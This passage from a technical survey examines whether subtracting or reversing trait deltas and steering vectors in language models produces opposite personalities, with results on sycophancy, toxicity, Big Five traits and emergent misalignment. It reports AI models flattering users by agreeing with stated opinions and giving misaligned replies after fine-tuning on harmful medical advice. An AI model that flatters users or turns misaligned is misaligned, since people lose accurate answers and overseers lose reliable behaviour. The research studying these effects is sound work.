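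The training-free delta also depends on both poles of the trait, because the researchers recorded the model under prompts that suppress the trait as well as prompts that induce it. We therefore can't tell from its results whether a delta built only from evil replies would improve a model's moral judgment.

Subtracting sycophancy made the models only slightly less likely to agree with users. The table shows scores on questions where the user has stated an opinion.

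| Subject | Llama before | Llama after subtraction | Qwen before | Qwen after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 95.25 | 92.09 | 93.40 | 88.01 |
| Philosophy | 91.16 | 88.24 | 98.35 | 96.99 |
| Politics | 83.48 | 75.31 | 80.14 | 80.26 |

If a political question has two answers and equal numbers of users favour each, a model that ignores the user's opinion would match it 50% of the time, and a contrarian model would match it less often. Llama's score of 75.31 is still well above 50, so it remains sycophantic, and Qwen did not improve at all. The training-free deltas had nearly eliminated Qwen's sycophancy under prompts that elicit it, so success on that test does not guarantee much change on others.

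### When less agreement becomes contrarianism

Reducing sycophancy can make a model disagree too much. Buchan (2026) demonstrated this in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* by steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activity, without changing its weights. Buchan presented the model with opposing opinions in separate conversations. For example, the user thinks cats are better than dogs in one conversation and that dogs are better than cats in another. Agreeing with both is good evidence of sycophancy, whereas agreeing with only one may reflect a stable preference.

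Buchan averaged the model's internal activity when it was about to disagree, subtracted the average for when it was about to agree, and added the difference to the model's activity as it wrote. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, average agreement fell from 93% to about 10%. The model also became less willing to confirm facts, including that the Earth is round. Its agreement with correct factual statements started at 96% and fell by about 14%.

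A test with only false statements would have missed this side effect. The model already rejected almost all of them, so it would have appeared to lose its sycophancy while remaining accurate.

A signed measure makes the change on matters of opinion clearer. Let

$$p = P(\text{endorses } X \mid \text{user favours } X) - P(\text{endorses } X \mid \text{user opposes } X)$$

A positive $p$ means the model follows the user, zero means the user's opinion makes no difference, and a negative $p$ means the model opposes the user. If every rejection of one side counts as support for the other, Buchan's averages give a $p$ of about +0.86 before steering (0.93 − 0.07) and −0.80 afterwards (0.10 − 0.90). By this measure, the model became almost as contrarian as it had been sycophantic.

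That calculation probably overstates the reversal, because the model had to begin with yes or no, and "no" can also mean that neither cats nor dogs are better. Reading the explanations would help separate contrarian replies from balanced ones. Buchan's direction also came from examples of both agreement and disagreement, so the result does not show that a delta trained only on sycophantic replies would also reverse.

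Bhalla and Gligorić (*SWAY*, 2026) also compare a model's agreement under positive and negative pressure from a prompt's wording. They found that telling models not to be sycophantic reduced the effect moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking a model to consider what it would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the model still responded to real evidence. A model with a sycophancy delta subtracted should also be checked for whether it responds to real evidence, since a stubborn model can resist pressure too.

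Counting only sycophantic answers can hide other failures. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of steering activity by sorting answers into honest, sycophantic and other, which includes refusals. At one strong setting of an existing method, Gemma-2-9B gave sycophantic answers to 18.6% of mathematics problems, compared with 82.9% at a weaker setting. But only 45.7% of its answers at the strong setting were honest, and more than a third were neither honest nor sycophantic.

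Chen and colleagues warn that removing sycophancy completely may make a model reject valid opinions. Their scoring cannot detect this because the user's suggestion always differs from the answer they count as honest. A test for contrarianism would also need cases in which the user is right.

The test should also give models enough space to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model cannot finish its reasoning, giving in to a user who is wrong and correcting its own mistake behave like results of a single tendency to change its answer, so suppressing one also suppresses the other. With longer replies, the two become separate, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. The paper recommends reporting how often models correct themselves alongside how often they give in.

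If subtracting evil or toxicity reversed the trait, the model would have to show active kindness where an ordinary assistant would show little. For example, if a user asked for the cheapest way to get rid of old paint, a model with more concern for others might warn against pouring it down the drain, even though the user did not ask about safety. Judges could compare how often the model gives such warnings before and after subtraction, and check that neither version fills its replies with needless ones.

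The comparison also needs scores from a model trained for the opposite trait. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* trained such a model for each trait to build the contrastive deltas, but does not report its scores. Running those models through the same tests would supply the missing term of a mirror ratio.

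## How the delta is built: contrasting pairs, imitation and filtering

Subtracting a delta reverses everything training added, including vocabulary, format and other habits unrelated to the trait. Developers can choose training data so that these unrelated changes cancel out, or filter them from a finished delta before subtracting it. Many of these methods need examples of the opposite trait, which weakens one of the main reasons for subtracting.

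### Differences between two trained styles

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* proposes the contrastive delta used as a baseline in the tests on evil and sycophancy. *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the length, vocabulary difficulty, sentence complexity, sentiment and politeness of writing.

They had GPT-4o-mini answer 7,000 everyday instructions in two contrasting styles, such as concise and verbose, and fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each set of answers. If $\theta_-$ and $\theta_+$ are the weights of the two copies, the edited model is

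$$\theta_\lambda = \theta_- + \lambda(\theta_+ - \theta_-)$$

The formula gives the concise model at $\lambda = 0$ and the verbose model at $\lambda = 1$. Wang and colleagues tested values from −0.5 to 1.5. Using a negative $\lambda$ here differs from applying an ordinary trait delta at a scale of −1, because the formula starts from a model that already writes concisely. A $\lambda$ of −0.5 tests whether that model can become even more concise.

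Style changed almost linearly with $\lambda$. On a scale that places the two trained models at 0 and 1, the mean squared deviation from the line was 0.0013 for sentence complexity, 0.0134 for length and 0.0158 for politeness. The typical errors were therefore about 4%, 12% and 13% of the distance between the two models. Answer quality changed gradually, without a sudden collapse at either end.

In a second experiment, closer to ordinary subtraction, Wang and colleagues applied the same differences to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an assistant trained for neither style. For length, they varied $\lambda$ from −1 to +1, and answers changed by about 199 tokens (words or parts of words) per unit, slightly more than in the first experiment. Sentiment changed about a third as fast as before, which they attribute partly to the assistant's more neutral starting point.

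For politeness, the style closest to a personality trait, they tested the assistant only from 0.5 to 2.5, which is toward rudeness. Subtraction might not have shown much anyway, because the models trained on polite and rude answers scored close together, at 1.85 and 2.07 on a scale where 0 is polite, 2 is neutral and 3 is impolite.

Subtraction was also easier in these experiments because Wang and colleagues chose the more ordinary style as the low pole. A judge gave the polite model's answers an average quality score of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for the rude model's. Smooth results at negative values are therefore weak evidence about the harder case of subtracting an ordinary style to reach an unusual one.

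Taking a difference cancels what the two training sets have in common but keeps every way in which they differ. The rude model used 1.30 syllables per word and the polite one 1.55, half the gap between the models trained on easy and hard vocabulary. Subtracting the rude-minus-polite difference should therefore make a model use longer words as well as make it more polite.

*Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) also starts with models fine-tuned at opposite ends of an attribute, but analyses blends of the two. These blends stay within the range that training covered.

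### Preference pairs against imitation

A developer can also show both poles to a single model during training. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, an unpublished draft dated 8 September 2026 with some results still pending, describes 134 trait adapters for Qwen3.5-4B. One hundred represent adjectives that psychologists use as markers of the Big Five, such as "kind" and "rude". A teacher model wrote both answers in each preference pair, writing the rejected answer as a character at the opposite pole. All the adapters used the same 445 prompts and started from the same random values.

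According to the draft, adapters for adjectives at the same pole of a trait have a mean cosine of +0.24, and those for adjectives at opposite poles have a mean cosine of −0.08. Negating one adapter changes the second figure to +0.08, which is an angle of about 85 degrees. Less than 1% of the negated adapter's squared norm therefore lies in the direction of the adapter for the opposite adjective.

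Subtracting the "kind" adapter's weights doesn't produce the "rude" adapter's weights. But two adapters for similar adjectives have a cosine similarity of only 0.24, so most of each adapter is specific to its own adjective. A negated "kind" adapter could lack everything specific to "rude" and still reverse the broader trait.

The two cosines give a rough estimate of what each adapter contains, if we assume it is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one common to all adapters, one that reverses with the pole, and one specific to the adjective. The common part's share of the squared norm is then half the sum of the cosines, and the reversing part's share is half their difference.

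The same study also trained adapters by imitation in its self-reflection stage, where a new adapter learned to reproduce transcripts the model had written in character. *Structure of the stage-two adapter space*, another unpublished page from the project, gives the cosines for both kinds of training.

| | Preference pairs | Self-written transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, same pole | +0.24 | +0.19 |
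| Mean cosine, opposite poles | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| Estimated share common to all adapters | 8% | 16% |
| Estimated share that reverses with the pole | 16% | 3% |

The project separately measured the common share at 7.9% and 15.1%, close to these estimates. The shared component is about half as large as the trait part with preference pairs, but nearly five times as large with transcripts, so negating a delta built from transcripts mostly reverses things unrelated to the trait.

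A control experiment in the draft suggests that consistent opposition in the data matters more than preference training. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs, the adapters no longer grouped by trait. Results from an earlier model also suggest that the shared component is the main source of asymmetry. In *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, opposite poles had a mean cosine of −0.21. After the researchers subtracted the average of all the adapters, the mean cosine was −0.34 for opposite poles and +0.38 for the same pole.

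### What subtracting the shared component does

The project's website, Personality in weight space, describes experiments in which the researchers added and subtracted only the direction that all the transcript-trained adapters share. Adding it turned advice with headings and lists into first-person replies in character, such as one beginning "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now."

Subtracting a shared conversational component from Qwen at a scale of −4 lowered first-person words from 36 to 22 per thousand and raised second-person words from 23 to 34. The replies read more like a manual, with more lists and a less varied vocabulary. Sun and colleagues blamed the loss of such a component for the disclaimers in their subtracted models. The Qwen result doesn't reproduce the disclaimers, but it shows that subtracting the component makes a model sound less like a person.

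A scale of −4 goes only slightly beyond ordinary negation here. Based on the published norms, a full transcript-trained adapter contains about 3.1 units of its shared direction, whereas an adapter trained on preference pairs contains about 0.6 units of its own. This is partly because the transcript-trained adapters are four times as large. In practice, the project adds them at a quarter of their strength.

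The researchers then repeated the transcript training five times with a character that had no distinctive personality. These neutral adapters had a cosine of 0.30 with the shared direction, compared with 0.39 for the trait adapters, so most of that direction comes from the training recipe. This suggests that subtraction could be improved by removing a neutral adapter from the trait delta before negating it. That would take only one extra training run and no examples of the opposite trait, but the researchers haven't tested it.

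The pair-trained and transcript-trained adapters for the same trait started from different random values, and the cosine similarity between their weights is almost exactly zero. But they shift the model's internal activity in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.53.

### Lopsided changes in behaviour

To test behaviour, the researchers in the draft used factor analysis, a method that finds a few dimensions behind many correlations, to combine the pair-trained adapters into five directions. They added and subtracted each direction at a scale of 2, and a judge gave the replies to 24 prompts scores from 1 to 7. The last two columns below split each pair of changes into the part that reverses with the sign and the part that doesn't.

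| Direction | Subtracted | Added | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | −2.1 | +1.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Competence | −3.5 | +0.7 | 2.1 | −1.4 |
| Fearful withdrawal | −1.9 | +0.2 | 1.05 | −0.85 |
| Arousal | −0.6 | +1.5 | 1.05 | +0.45 |
| Imagination | −2.1 | +1.1 | 1.6 | −0.5 |

The direction labelled fearful withdrawal points toward emotional stability, so subtracting it made the model less stable. The odd part is larger than the even part in all five cases. In Sun and colleagues' low deltas, the even part was larger.

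Much of the imbalance for competence arises because the starting model had little room to score higher. The judge scored competence as conscientiousness, on which the starting model already had 5.7 out of 7. Adding the direction raised the score by 54% of the room above it, and subtracting the direction lowered the score by 74% of the room below it. For imagination, which started at 5.5, the figures were 73% for addition and 47% for subtraction.

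Every subtraction also lowered both judged conscientiousness and judged intellect, much as contrastive deltas did in the earlier test on Qwen. A character can be cold or quiet without being careless or dull, so subtraction may have made the answers worse in general, or the judge may have rated unpleasant replies as less competent. Either way, part of the 3.5-point fall in competence could come from this general decline.

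The fearful-withdrawal direction is even less specific. It moved all five judged scales by similar amounts, according to the website's page on *Behaviour*. The effects of mixing directions were also hard to predict. The researchers combined the Big Five directions in ten ways, and the scores typically differed from the sum of the separate effects by about half. Combining directions that reinforced each other worked better than combining opposing ones.

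The draft gives the scale of these weight changes in units of one adapter's norm, but *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both*, also on the website, reports that the calculation left out a factor of two. A scale of 2 therefore changes the weights by about as much as one average adapter. The same page reports that 59% of the replies stopped mid-sentence at the length limit, so the judge often scored unfinished answers.

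The correction makes subtraction look better in the earlier comparison on Qwen, which used the same scale. In that comparison, contrastive deltas moved traits further than Persona Cartography's own ten Big Five factor adapters. Those deltas had seemed twice as large as a single adapter, but they were about the same size.

Averaging may explain the advantage. As *Do the Dials Turn One Thing* notes, each of these deltas is a difference between two averages. With ten adjectives per pole, the subtraction cancels the part common to both poles, and the averaging removes most of what is specific to each adjective. By the estimates above, the trait part then makes up about 81% of the squared norm instead of 16%, so a weight change of the same size goes more than twice as far along the trait. The advantage would be smaller over a low-pole adapter trained on a broad description of the trait, which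 probably contains more of the trait part than a single-adjective adapter does.

### The questionnaire's yes-bias

A questionnaire would have missed most of these effects. Across the adapters, the tendency to agree with statements, already strong in the unmodified Qwen, correlated at 0.72 with neuroticism scores on the Big Five Inventory. Self-ratings of agreeableness were even slightly higher for adapters built from disagreeable adjectives than for those built from agreeable ones, although the difference could be chance.

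This bias could distort a subtraction result. Suppose agreement counts toward a trait on eight statements and against it on two. If subtraction makes the model agree half a point less with every statement, the average trait score falls by 0.3 points even though the trait hasn't changed. If training for either pole makes a model agree more, subtracting either delta would lower the score. Sun and colleagues found such a pattern, but they used open interview questions, so this explanation is less likely for their results.

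The draft also used TRAIT, a benchmark of 1,600 questions about what to do in particular situations. TRAIT correctly separated the two poles of all five traits, while the inventory did so for only two. Self-ratings on the inventory correlated with the judge's scores at 0.40 for extraversion but only 0.04 for openness.

### Filtering with a second adapter

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, try to subtract only the faulty part of a bad model. They train two LoRA adapters for LLaMA-7B: an expert trained on ordinary instructions and an anti-expert trained on false or toxic answers. Producing convincing falsehoods still requires grammar and logic, so subtracting the whole anti-expert also removes useful abilities.

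Hu and colleagues work on each row of the weight-change matrices. Let $v_+$ be a row of the expert's matrix and $v_-$ the same row of the anti-expert's, with a hat marking a row rescaled to length 1. The sum $\hat v_+ + \hat v_-$ points halfway between the two rows, and they treat this as the direction of general ability. They remove from $v_-$ its projection onto this direction, treat the remainder as the fault, and subtract $\lambda$ times the fault from the expert.

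Some algebra shows what the remainder is:

$$\text{fault} = \frac{|v_-|}{2}\,(\hat v_- - \hat v_+)$$

This is a contrastive delta, computed row by row. If the two rows have equal length, write them as $v_+ = c + t$ and $v_- = c - t$, where $c$ is what they share and $t$ now points toward the good behaviour. Plain subtraction and the filtered version then give

$$v_+ - \lambda v_- = (1-\lambda)c + (1+\lambda)t, \qquad v_+ - \lambda\,\text{fault} = c + (1+\lambda)t$$

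Plain and filtered subtraction strengthen the good behaviour equally, but plain subtraction also removes the shared abilities, and at $\lambda = 1$ none of them remain. Consistent with this, plain subtraction produced repetitive text in the experiments when $\lambda$ was above 0.6. At 0.6, the model's output was repetitive and stated that a tortoise is faster than a hare in real life, and at 1.0 its answer was completely corrupted. The filtered model answered coherently at 0.6, and its truthfulness kept improving at higher values.

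The gains over the expert were modest. The table shows results for the expert trained on the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, using the best $\lambda$ for each method.

| Model | Truthful answers | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-expert | 8.1% | 49.0% |
| Expert | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| Expert, plain subtraction | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Expert, filtered subtraction | 34.6% | 6.0% |

The toxicity test had only 200 prompts, so the best result was 12 toxic replies instead of 25. With another instruction dataset, WizardLM, the filtered method raised the share of truthful answers only from 25.0% to 25.5%. Removing a habit of lying probably can't supply facts that the model never learned.

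The expert model already has the desired trait, so these experiments test whether subtraction adds anything to training on good examples. Non-toxic and truthful examples are easy to find, because ordinary instruction data will do. For extraversion, training on ordinary data would produce a neutral model, and the method would need introverted dialogue to produce an opposite one.

### Filtering with unrelated models

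Damirchi and colleagues avoid needing examples of the opposite trait by comparing a toxicity delta with seven unrelated fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, including ones trained on physics and Roman history. Their filter, described earlier, removes the directions that the deltas share. The eigenvalue cutoff is 0.85, which for two deltas means that the matching directions are less than about 23 degrees apart.

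| LLaMA-2-7B | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Average on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole delta subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Filtered delta subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

The 47% reduction in the paper's abstract is a drop of 47 points on ToxiGen, or 59% of the starting score. Filtering may help partly by allowing stronger subtraction, which lowered toxicity further until performance on other tasks began to fall. That decline was slower when the comparison included more unrelated models.

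If the cutoff is too high, the filter leaves shared abilities in the delta, and subtraction damages them. But at 0.80 the filter also removed part of the toxicity direction, so the edited model remained more toxic. Toxicity is a one-pole trait, so these results can't show whether a filtered delta would turn an extravert into an introvert. To test that, a developer could filter an extraversion delta against deltas for the other four traits, leaving out the introversion delta because the filter ignores signs.

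### What the opposite examples cost

| Way of building the delta | Examples of the opposite pole | Training runs for one trait |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | One |
| Difference between two styles | A full set | Two |
| Preference pairs with both poles | The rejected answers | One |
| Self-written transcripts | None | One, after the model can play the character |
| Hu and colleagues' filter | Ordinary or opposite examples | Two |
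| Damirchi and colleagues' filter | None | One, plus unrelated models |

If a developer's pairs already contain both poles of a trait, they can train for the opposite without new text by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Subtraction therefore saves only one training run for a small adapter. *Trait Activation in Silicon* (Li, Wu and colleagues) uses adapters for both directions of each trait. Training an adapter for the opposite is safer for a developer who wants one fixed opposite personality, because the training then covers the behaviour that users will see.

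Subtraction saves more training when the developer wants many strengths of a style or wants to use it on many tasks. Getting an intermediate style by mixing two sets of training examples requires a new fine-tune for every mixture. Wang and colleagues instead adjust the strength of a stored difference, with one multiplication and one addition per weight. They found that differences learned from everyday instructions worked on mathematics, code and Chinese text. Covering five styles on three tasks would take 30 fine-tuned models if each combination needed its own pair, but 10 if one pair per style worked on all three tasks.

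Opposite examples may also be easier to make than expected. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) used 800 pairs, made by inserting two contrasting words into template sentences, to train a method for steering Gemma-3-1B in two directions. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) describes parallel corpora, which express the same content in different styles, as expensive and presents a way to control style without them.

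For extraversion, a teacher model can write the opposite examples from a description with high and low swapped. The opposite of sycophancy is less clear, so someone must first decide whether it is candour or contrarianism. A filter built from unrelated models avoids that decision, but leaves the developer with no model of the opposite trait to check the result against.

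## Evidence from steering activations in both directions

Activation steering adds a trait direction, which is a list of numbers, to a model's internal signals while the model runs. The weights stay unchanged, so the effect ends when a developer stops adding the direction.

Reversing the sign of a steering vector is as easy as reversing the sign of a weight delta, and researchers often assume that it produces the opposite trait. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of how steering affects the writing and grading of short answers, treats a negative strength on an "evil" direction as steering toward "more good".

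Steering can show whether shifting a model's activations in the reverse of a trait's direction produces the opposite trait. If shifting them one way makes a model outgoing and shifting them the other way makes it reserved, then a weight change that shifts activations along the same direction could also produce either trait, depending on whether it is added or subtracted.

Steering evidence can't show that an ordinary trait delta moves that signal cleanly. Most steering directions are differences between a model's average activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't, so they resemble contrastive deltas, in which the shared component has cancelled. Steering also usually adds the same vector at one layer whatever the text, while a delta changes many layers and its effect depends on the input. The two methods can give different results. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral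 Control*, reversing a steering vector reduced Llama's sycophancy much less than subtracting the training-free delta did.

### Three ways to use a direction

Sheta, in *Not Neurotic Enough!*, work from the University of Waterloo presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, compared three kinds of steering on small instruction-tuned Llama models. Activation addition adds the difference between two average activities. Probe steering uses the direction along which a probe reads the trait. Directional ablation removes the part of a signal $h$ that lies along the direction. If $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the signal becomes

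$$h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Only activation addition reliably raised and lowered all of the Big Five traits. Probe steering and ablation gave partial control at best. *The Steerable Self*, a second abstract on the same work, reports that activation addition raised average judge scores by about 25% at the best layer, but gives no matching figure for lowering a trait.

Ablation's weakness makes sense because ablation can only remove the component along a trait direction, so it cannot push a model toward the opposite pole. If an activation has a component of 3 along an extraversion direction, ablation brings it to 0, while adding −5 times the unit direction brings it to −2.

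The poor results for probes show that a direction can reveal a trait without controlling it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Frising and Balcells similarly found linear directions for the Big Five to be effective probes but weaker steering vectors. Finding a trait's direction inside a delta would therefore be weak evidence that subtracting the delta reverses the trait.

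Steering changed agreeableness and extraversion most reliably, while neuroticism was hard to shift in either direction. Limited headroom can't easily explain this, since a model that starts out calm has plenty of room to become anxious. Neuroticism was also the trait for which inverted adapters matched trained ones on Gemma, so the difficulty of steering it in small Llama models doesn't rule out successful subtraction elsewhere. The models differ, and an adapter spread over many layers may be able to shift a trait that a single vector can't.

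### Scores at negative strengths

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues built ten directions, one for each pole of the Big Five, by contrasting prompts that elicit a trait with prompts that suppress it. They steered with each direction at several strengths, including −1, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies from 0 to 100 for that trait.

| Trait | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
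| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

All nine scores fell at a strength of −1 and rose at +1, though dependability and calm were already near the maximum. The tenth trait, carelessness, rose from 2.8 to 96.2 at a strength of 2.

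A model that scores 23.2 for being outgoing could be reserved or just flat. Feng and colleagues' other test is more useful because its scale runs from a trait to its opposite. They turned the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory into scenarios and had a judge score the replies from 1 to 5. For most traits, the scores rose almost in a straight line as the strength went from −1 to 2, with correlations above 0.9.

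They also found that adding the outgoing direction and subtracting the solitary one raised extraversion more than adding the outgoing direction alone. Subtracting a low-pole vector therefore raised the trait, whereas subtracting Sun and colleagues' low-pole deltas never did. But this was an easier test, because the outgoing and solitary directions have a strongly negative cosine, so subtracting one is much like adding more of the other.

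In *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Su found two-way control with a different kind of direction. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and looked for features that were active mostly in reactions at one end of a trait. The extraversion feature was active in 429 of 500 high-extraversion reactions and 110 of 500 low-extraversion ones.

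Zhang, Wang and Su tried candidate features at strengths from −1 to +1 and kept those that changed the trait coherently as the strength varied, so some of the two-way response results from this selection. But the chosen features also shifted the model's choices in both directions on a separate set of situations, and its replies remained valid. They counted invalid replies separately, so a broken model could not be mistaken for one with a reversed personality.

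### Traits that aligned models resist

Steering produced little self-interest in Feng and colleagues' experiments, with a score of only 20.8 at a strength of 2, which they attribute to safety training. Subtracting the compassionate direction left the model mostly compassionate, with a score of 71.8. Steering can weaken a trait even when its opposite is hard to produce. Carelessness also conflicts with a model's training, yet it was easy to induce, so we can't predict how hard a trait is to induce just from whether it is undesirable.

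A direction may also be weak because the model wouldn't produce good examples to build it from. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi found a clear case while testing 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They raised the steering strength from 0 to 2.5 and had a judge score each trait from 0 to 100.

A trait counted as natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points. It counted as steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. Traits that started below 70 and gained fewer than 10 points counted as intractable, as did traits for which no usable direction could be built.

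| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

Evil is one of the six intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write evil replies, so there were no activations from such replies to average into a direction. But when the researchers took an evil direction from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model, the trait appeared, and the remaining refusals were in the model's written reasoning. Fine-tuning on text from another source doesn't require the model to write replies that show the trait, which is one advantage of trait deltas over directions that depend on a model's own replies.

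Zeng, Emami and Choi tested no negative strengths, so we can't tell from their categories which traits reverse. Testing subtraction would be most informative for the natural traits, which can decrease the most.

### A theorem about suppressing one trait and keeping another

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, state a theorem about what they call persona negation. It concerns a model that should show trait $i$ but not trait $j$. To a signal $h$ they add the full steering vector for $i$ and $\lambda$ times the vector for $j$:

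$$h(\lambda) = h + v_i + \lambda v_j$$

A negative $\lambda$ subtracts trait $j$. The result depends on the cosine $\rho$ between the two vectors.

Their first assumption is that trait scores are locally linear. A small push changes a trait's score in proportion to how far the push goes along that trait's direction, with an error that grows at most with the square of the push. If we ignore the error, the two scores change by

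$$\Delta g_i = a_i\big(\|v_i\| + \lambda\rho\|v_j\|\big), \qquad \Delta g_j = a_j\big(\rho\|v_i\| + \lambda\|v_j\|\big)$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are positive constants. The logic of the theorem is easy to see from these equations:

- If the traits are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), $\lambda$ affects only trait $j$. The theorem says that any $\lambda$ below a certain negative threshold suppresses $j$ and preserves $i$.
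- If the traits are contradictory ($\rho < 0$), subtracting $j$ also strengthens $i$. The theorem gives a range of negative values that work.
- If the traits are similar ($\rho > 0$), subtracting $j$ weakens $i$ too, and the theorem offers no guarantee for negative values.

Very strong subtraction isn't safe, even though the guarantee for unrelated traits states no lower limit on $\lambda$. The error bound for trait $i$ grows with the magnitude of $\lambda$, and a large push leaves the region where the scores are assumed to be linear.

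Suppression is also weaker than reversal, because the theorem guarantees only that the score for $j$ stays some fixed amount below its maximum. If that amount were 30 points out of 100, a model scoring 65 would count as suppressed. Another theorem in the paper, on building a new trait from existing ones, has the same two conditions as Li and colleagues' result. Subtraction alone can never satisfy the condition with the squared term.

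*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) describes steering experiments on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-8B in which changing one Big Five trait also changed others, even after the researchers had made the trait directions perpendicular. Making them perpendicular also sometimes weakened the steering. A cosine of zero between two trait directions therefore doesn't ensure that subtracting one trait leaves the other unchanged. Ma and colleagues' own experiments don't test the theorem, because they compare ways of measuring personality.

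Their second assumption matters more for weight deltas. It says that fine-tuning for a trait shifts the signal by approximately

$$c\,(h \cdot \mu)\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the trait's direction scaled to length 1 and $c$ is a positive constant. Such a delta multiplies whatever amount of the trait is already in the signal. Adding it multiplies that component by $1 + c$. If subtracting it has the reverse effect, the component is multiplied by $1 - c$.

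Suppose the component is 2 and $c$ is 0.5. Adding the delta raises the component to 3, and subtracting it lowers it to 1, so subtraction makes the model less extraverted but not introverted. Subtraction reverses the trait only if $c$ is greater than 1. A steering vector shifts the component by a fixed amount, so a large enough shift can change its sign. If deltas scale the component like this, steering could reverse a trait that plain negation only weakens.

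Real deltas probably don't follow this formula exactly. It implies that an extraversion delta would make an introverted signal more introverted, by turning a component of −2 into −3. Training on extraverted dialogue should make such a signal less introverted.

### Steering away during training

Subtracting a direction during training can even strengthen a trait. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, a study of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics.

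Researchers fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice. To find a misalignment direction, they subtracted a model's average activity during aligned replies from its average activity during misaligned ones. They then repeated the training while subtracting this direction from the model's activity at three middle or later layers. As a control, they did the same with random directions of equal size. They switched off all steering before testing the models on eight open-ended questions unrelated to writing code, the training task in the original misalignment studies.

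The table gives the share of replies that a judge rated both coherent and misaligned, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | No steering | Steered away from misalignment | Steered along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The increase appeared in every run. Random directions lowered misalignment, so the increase wasn't a general effect of disturbing the model.

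Drake and Eberstadt explain this effect as compensation. In an invented example, a model needs a misalignment level of 5 to fit the medical data, and steering subtracts 2 throughout training. The model must therefore learn a level of 7, which remains when the researchers switch off the steering. Preventative steering, an existing technique, uses the same effect in reverse. If steering adds 2 during training, the model needs to learn only 3.

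The example is too simple to fit all the results. It predicts that stronger steering increases misalignment more, as happened in the 7B model. But in the one 32B run that tested two strengths, misalignment was 33.5% at the weaker strength and 31.3% at the stronger one.

Compensation also doesn't occur in every setting. When Drake and Eberstadt trained LoRA adapters on insecure code, removing the misalignment direction during training cut broad misalignment from about 5% to about 1%. They suggest that misalignment was an easy way to fit the code examples, so blocking it led training to a narrower solution. In the medical data the harm is explicit, and misalignment is part of a solution spread over many directions, so pushing against one of them causes training to compensate.

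They present this as an interpretation, and the two experiments don't isolate the cause. One used insecure code, LoRA and ablation, while the other used medical advice, full fine-tuning and subtraction. The choice between ablation and subtraction might matter by itself, because ablation leaves no fixed offset for the model to overcome. The increase also comes from one dataset and one model family, with one group of layers tested in each model.

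The risk of strengthening the trait arises when training continues after the subtraction; the result doesn't imply that subtracting a delta from a finished model will do so. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the misalignment direction from the 32B model after its medical training, misaligned replies fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. In the invented example, a developer who subtracts a delta of 2 and then trains on the medical data would end up with a trait level of 5, as if the subtraction had never happened. If the developer later added the delta back, the level would rise to 7.
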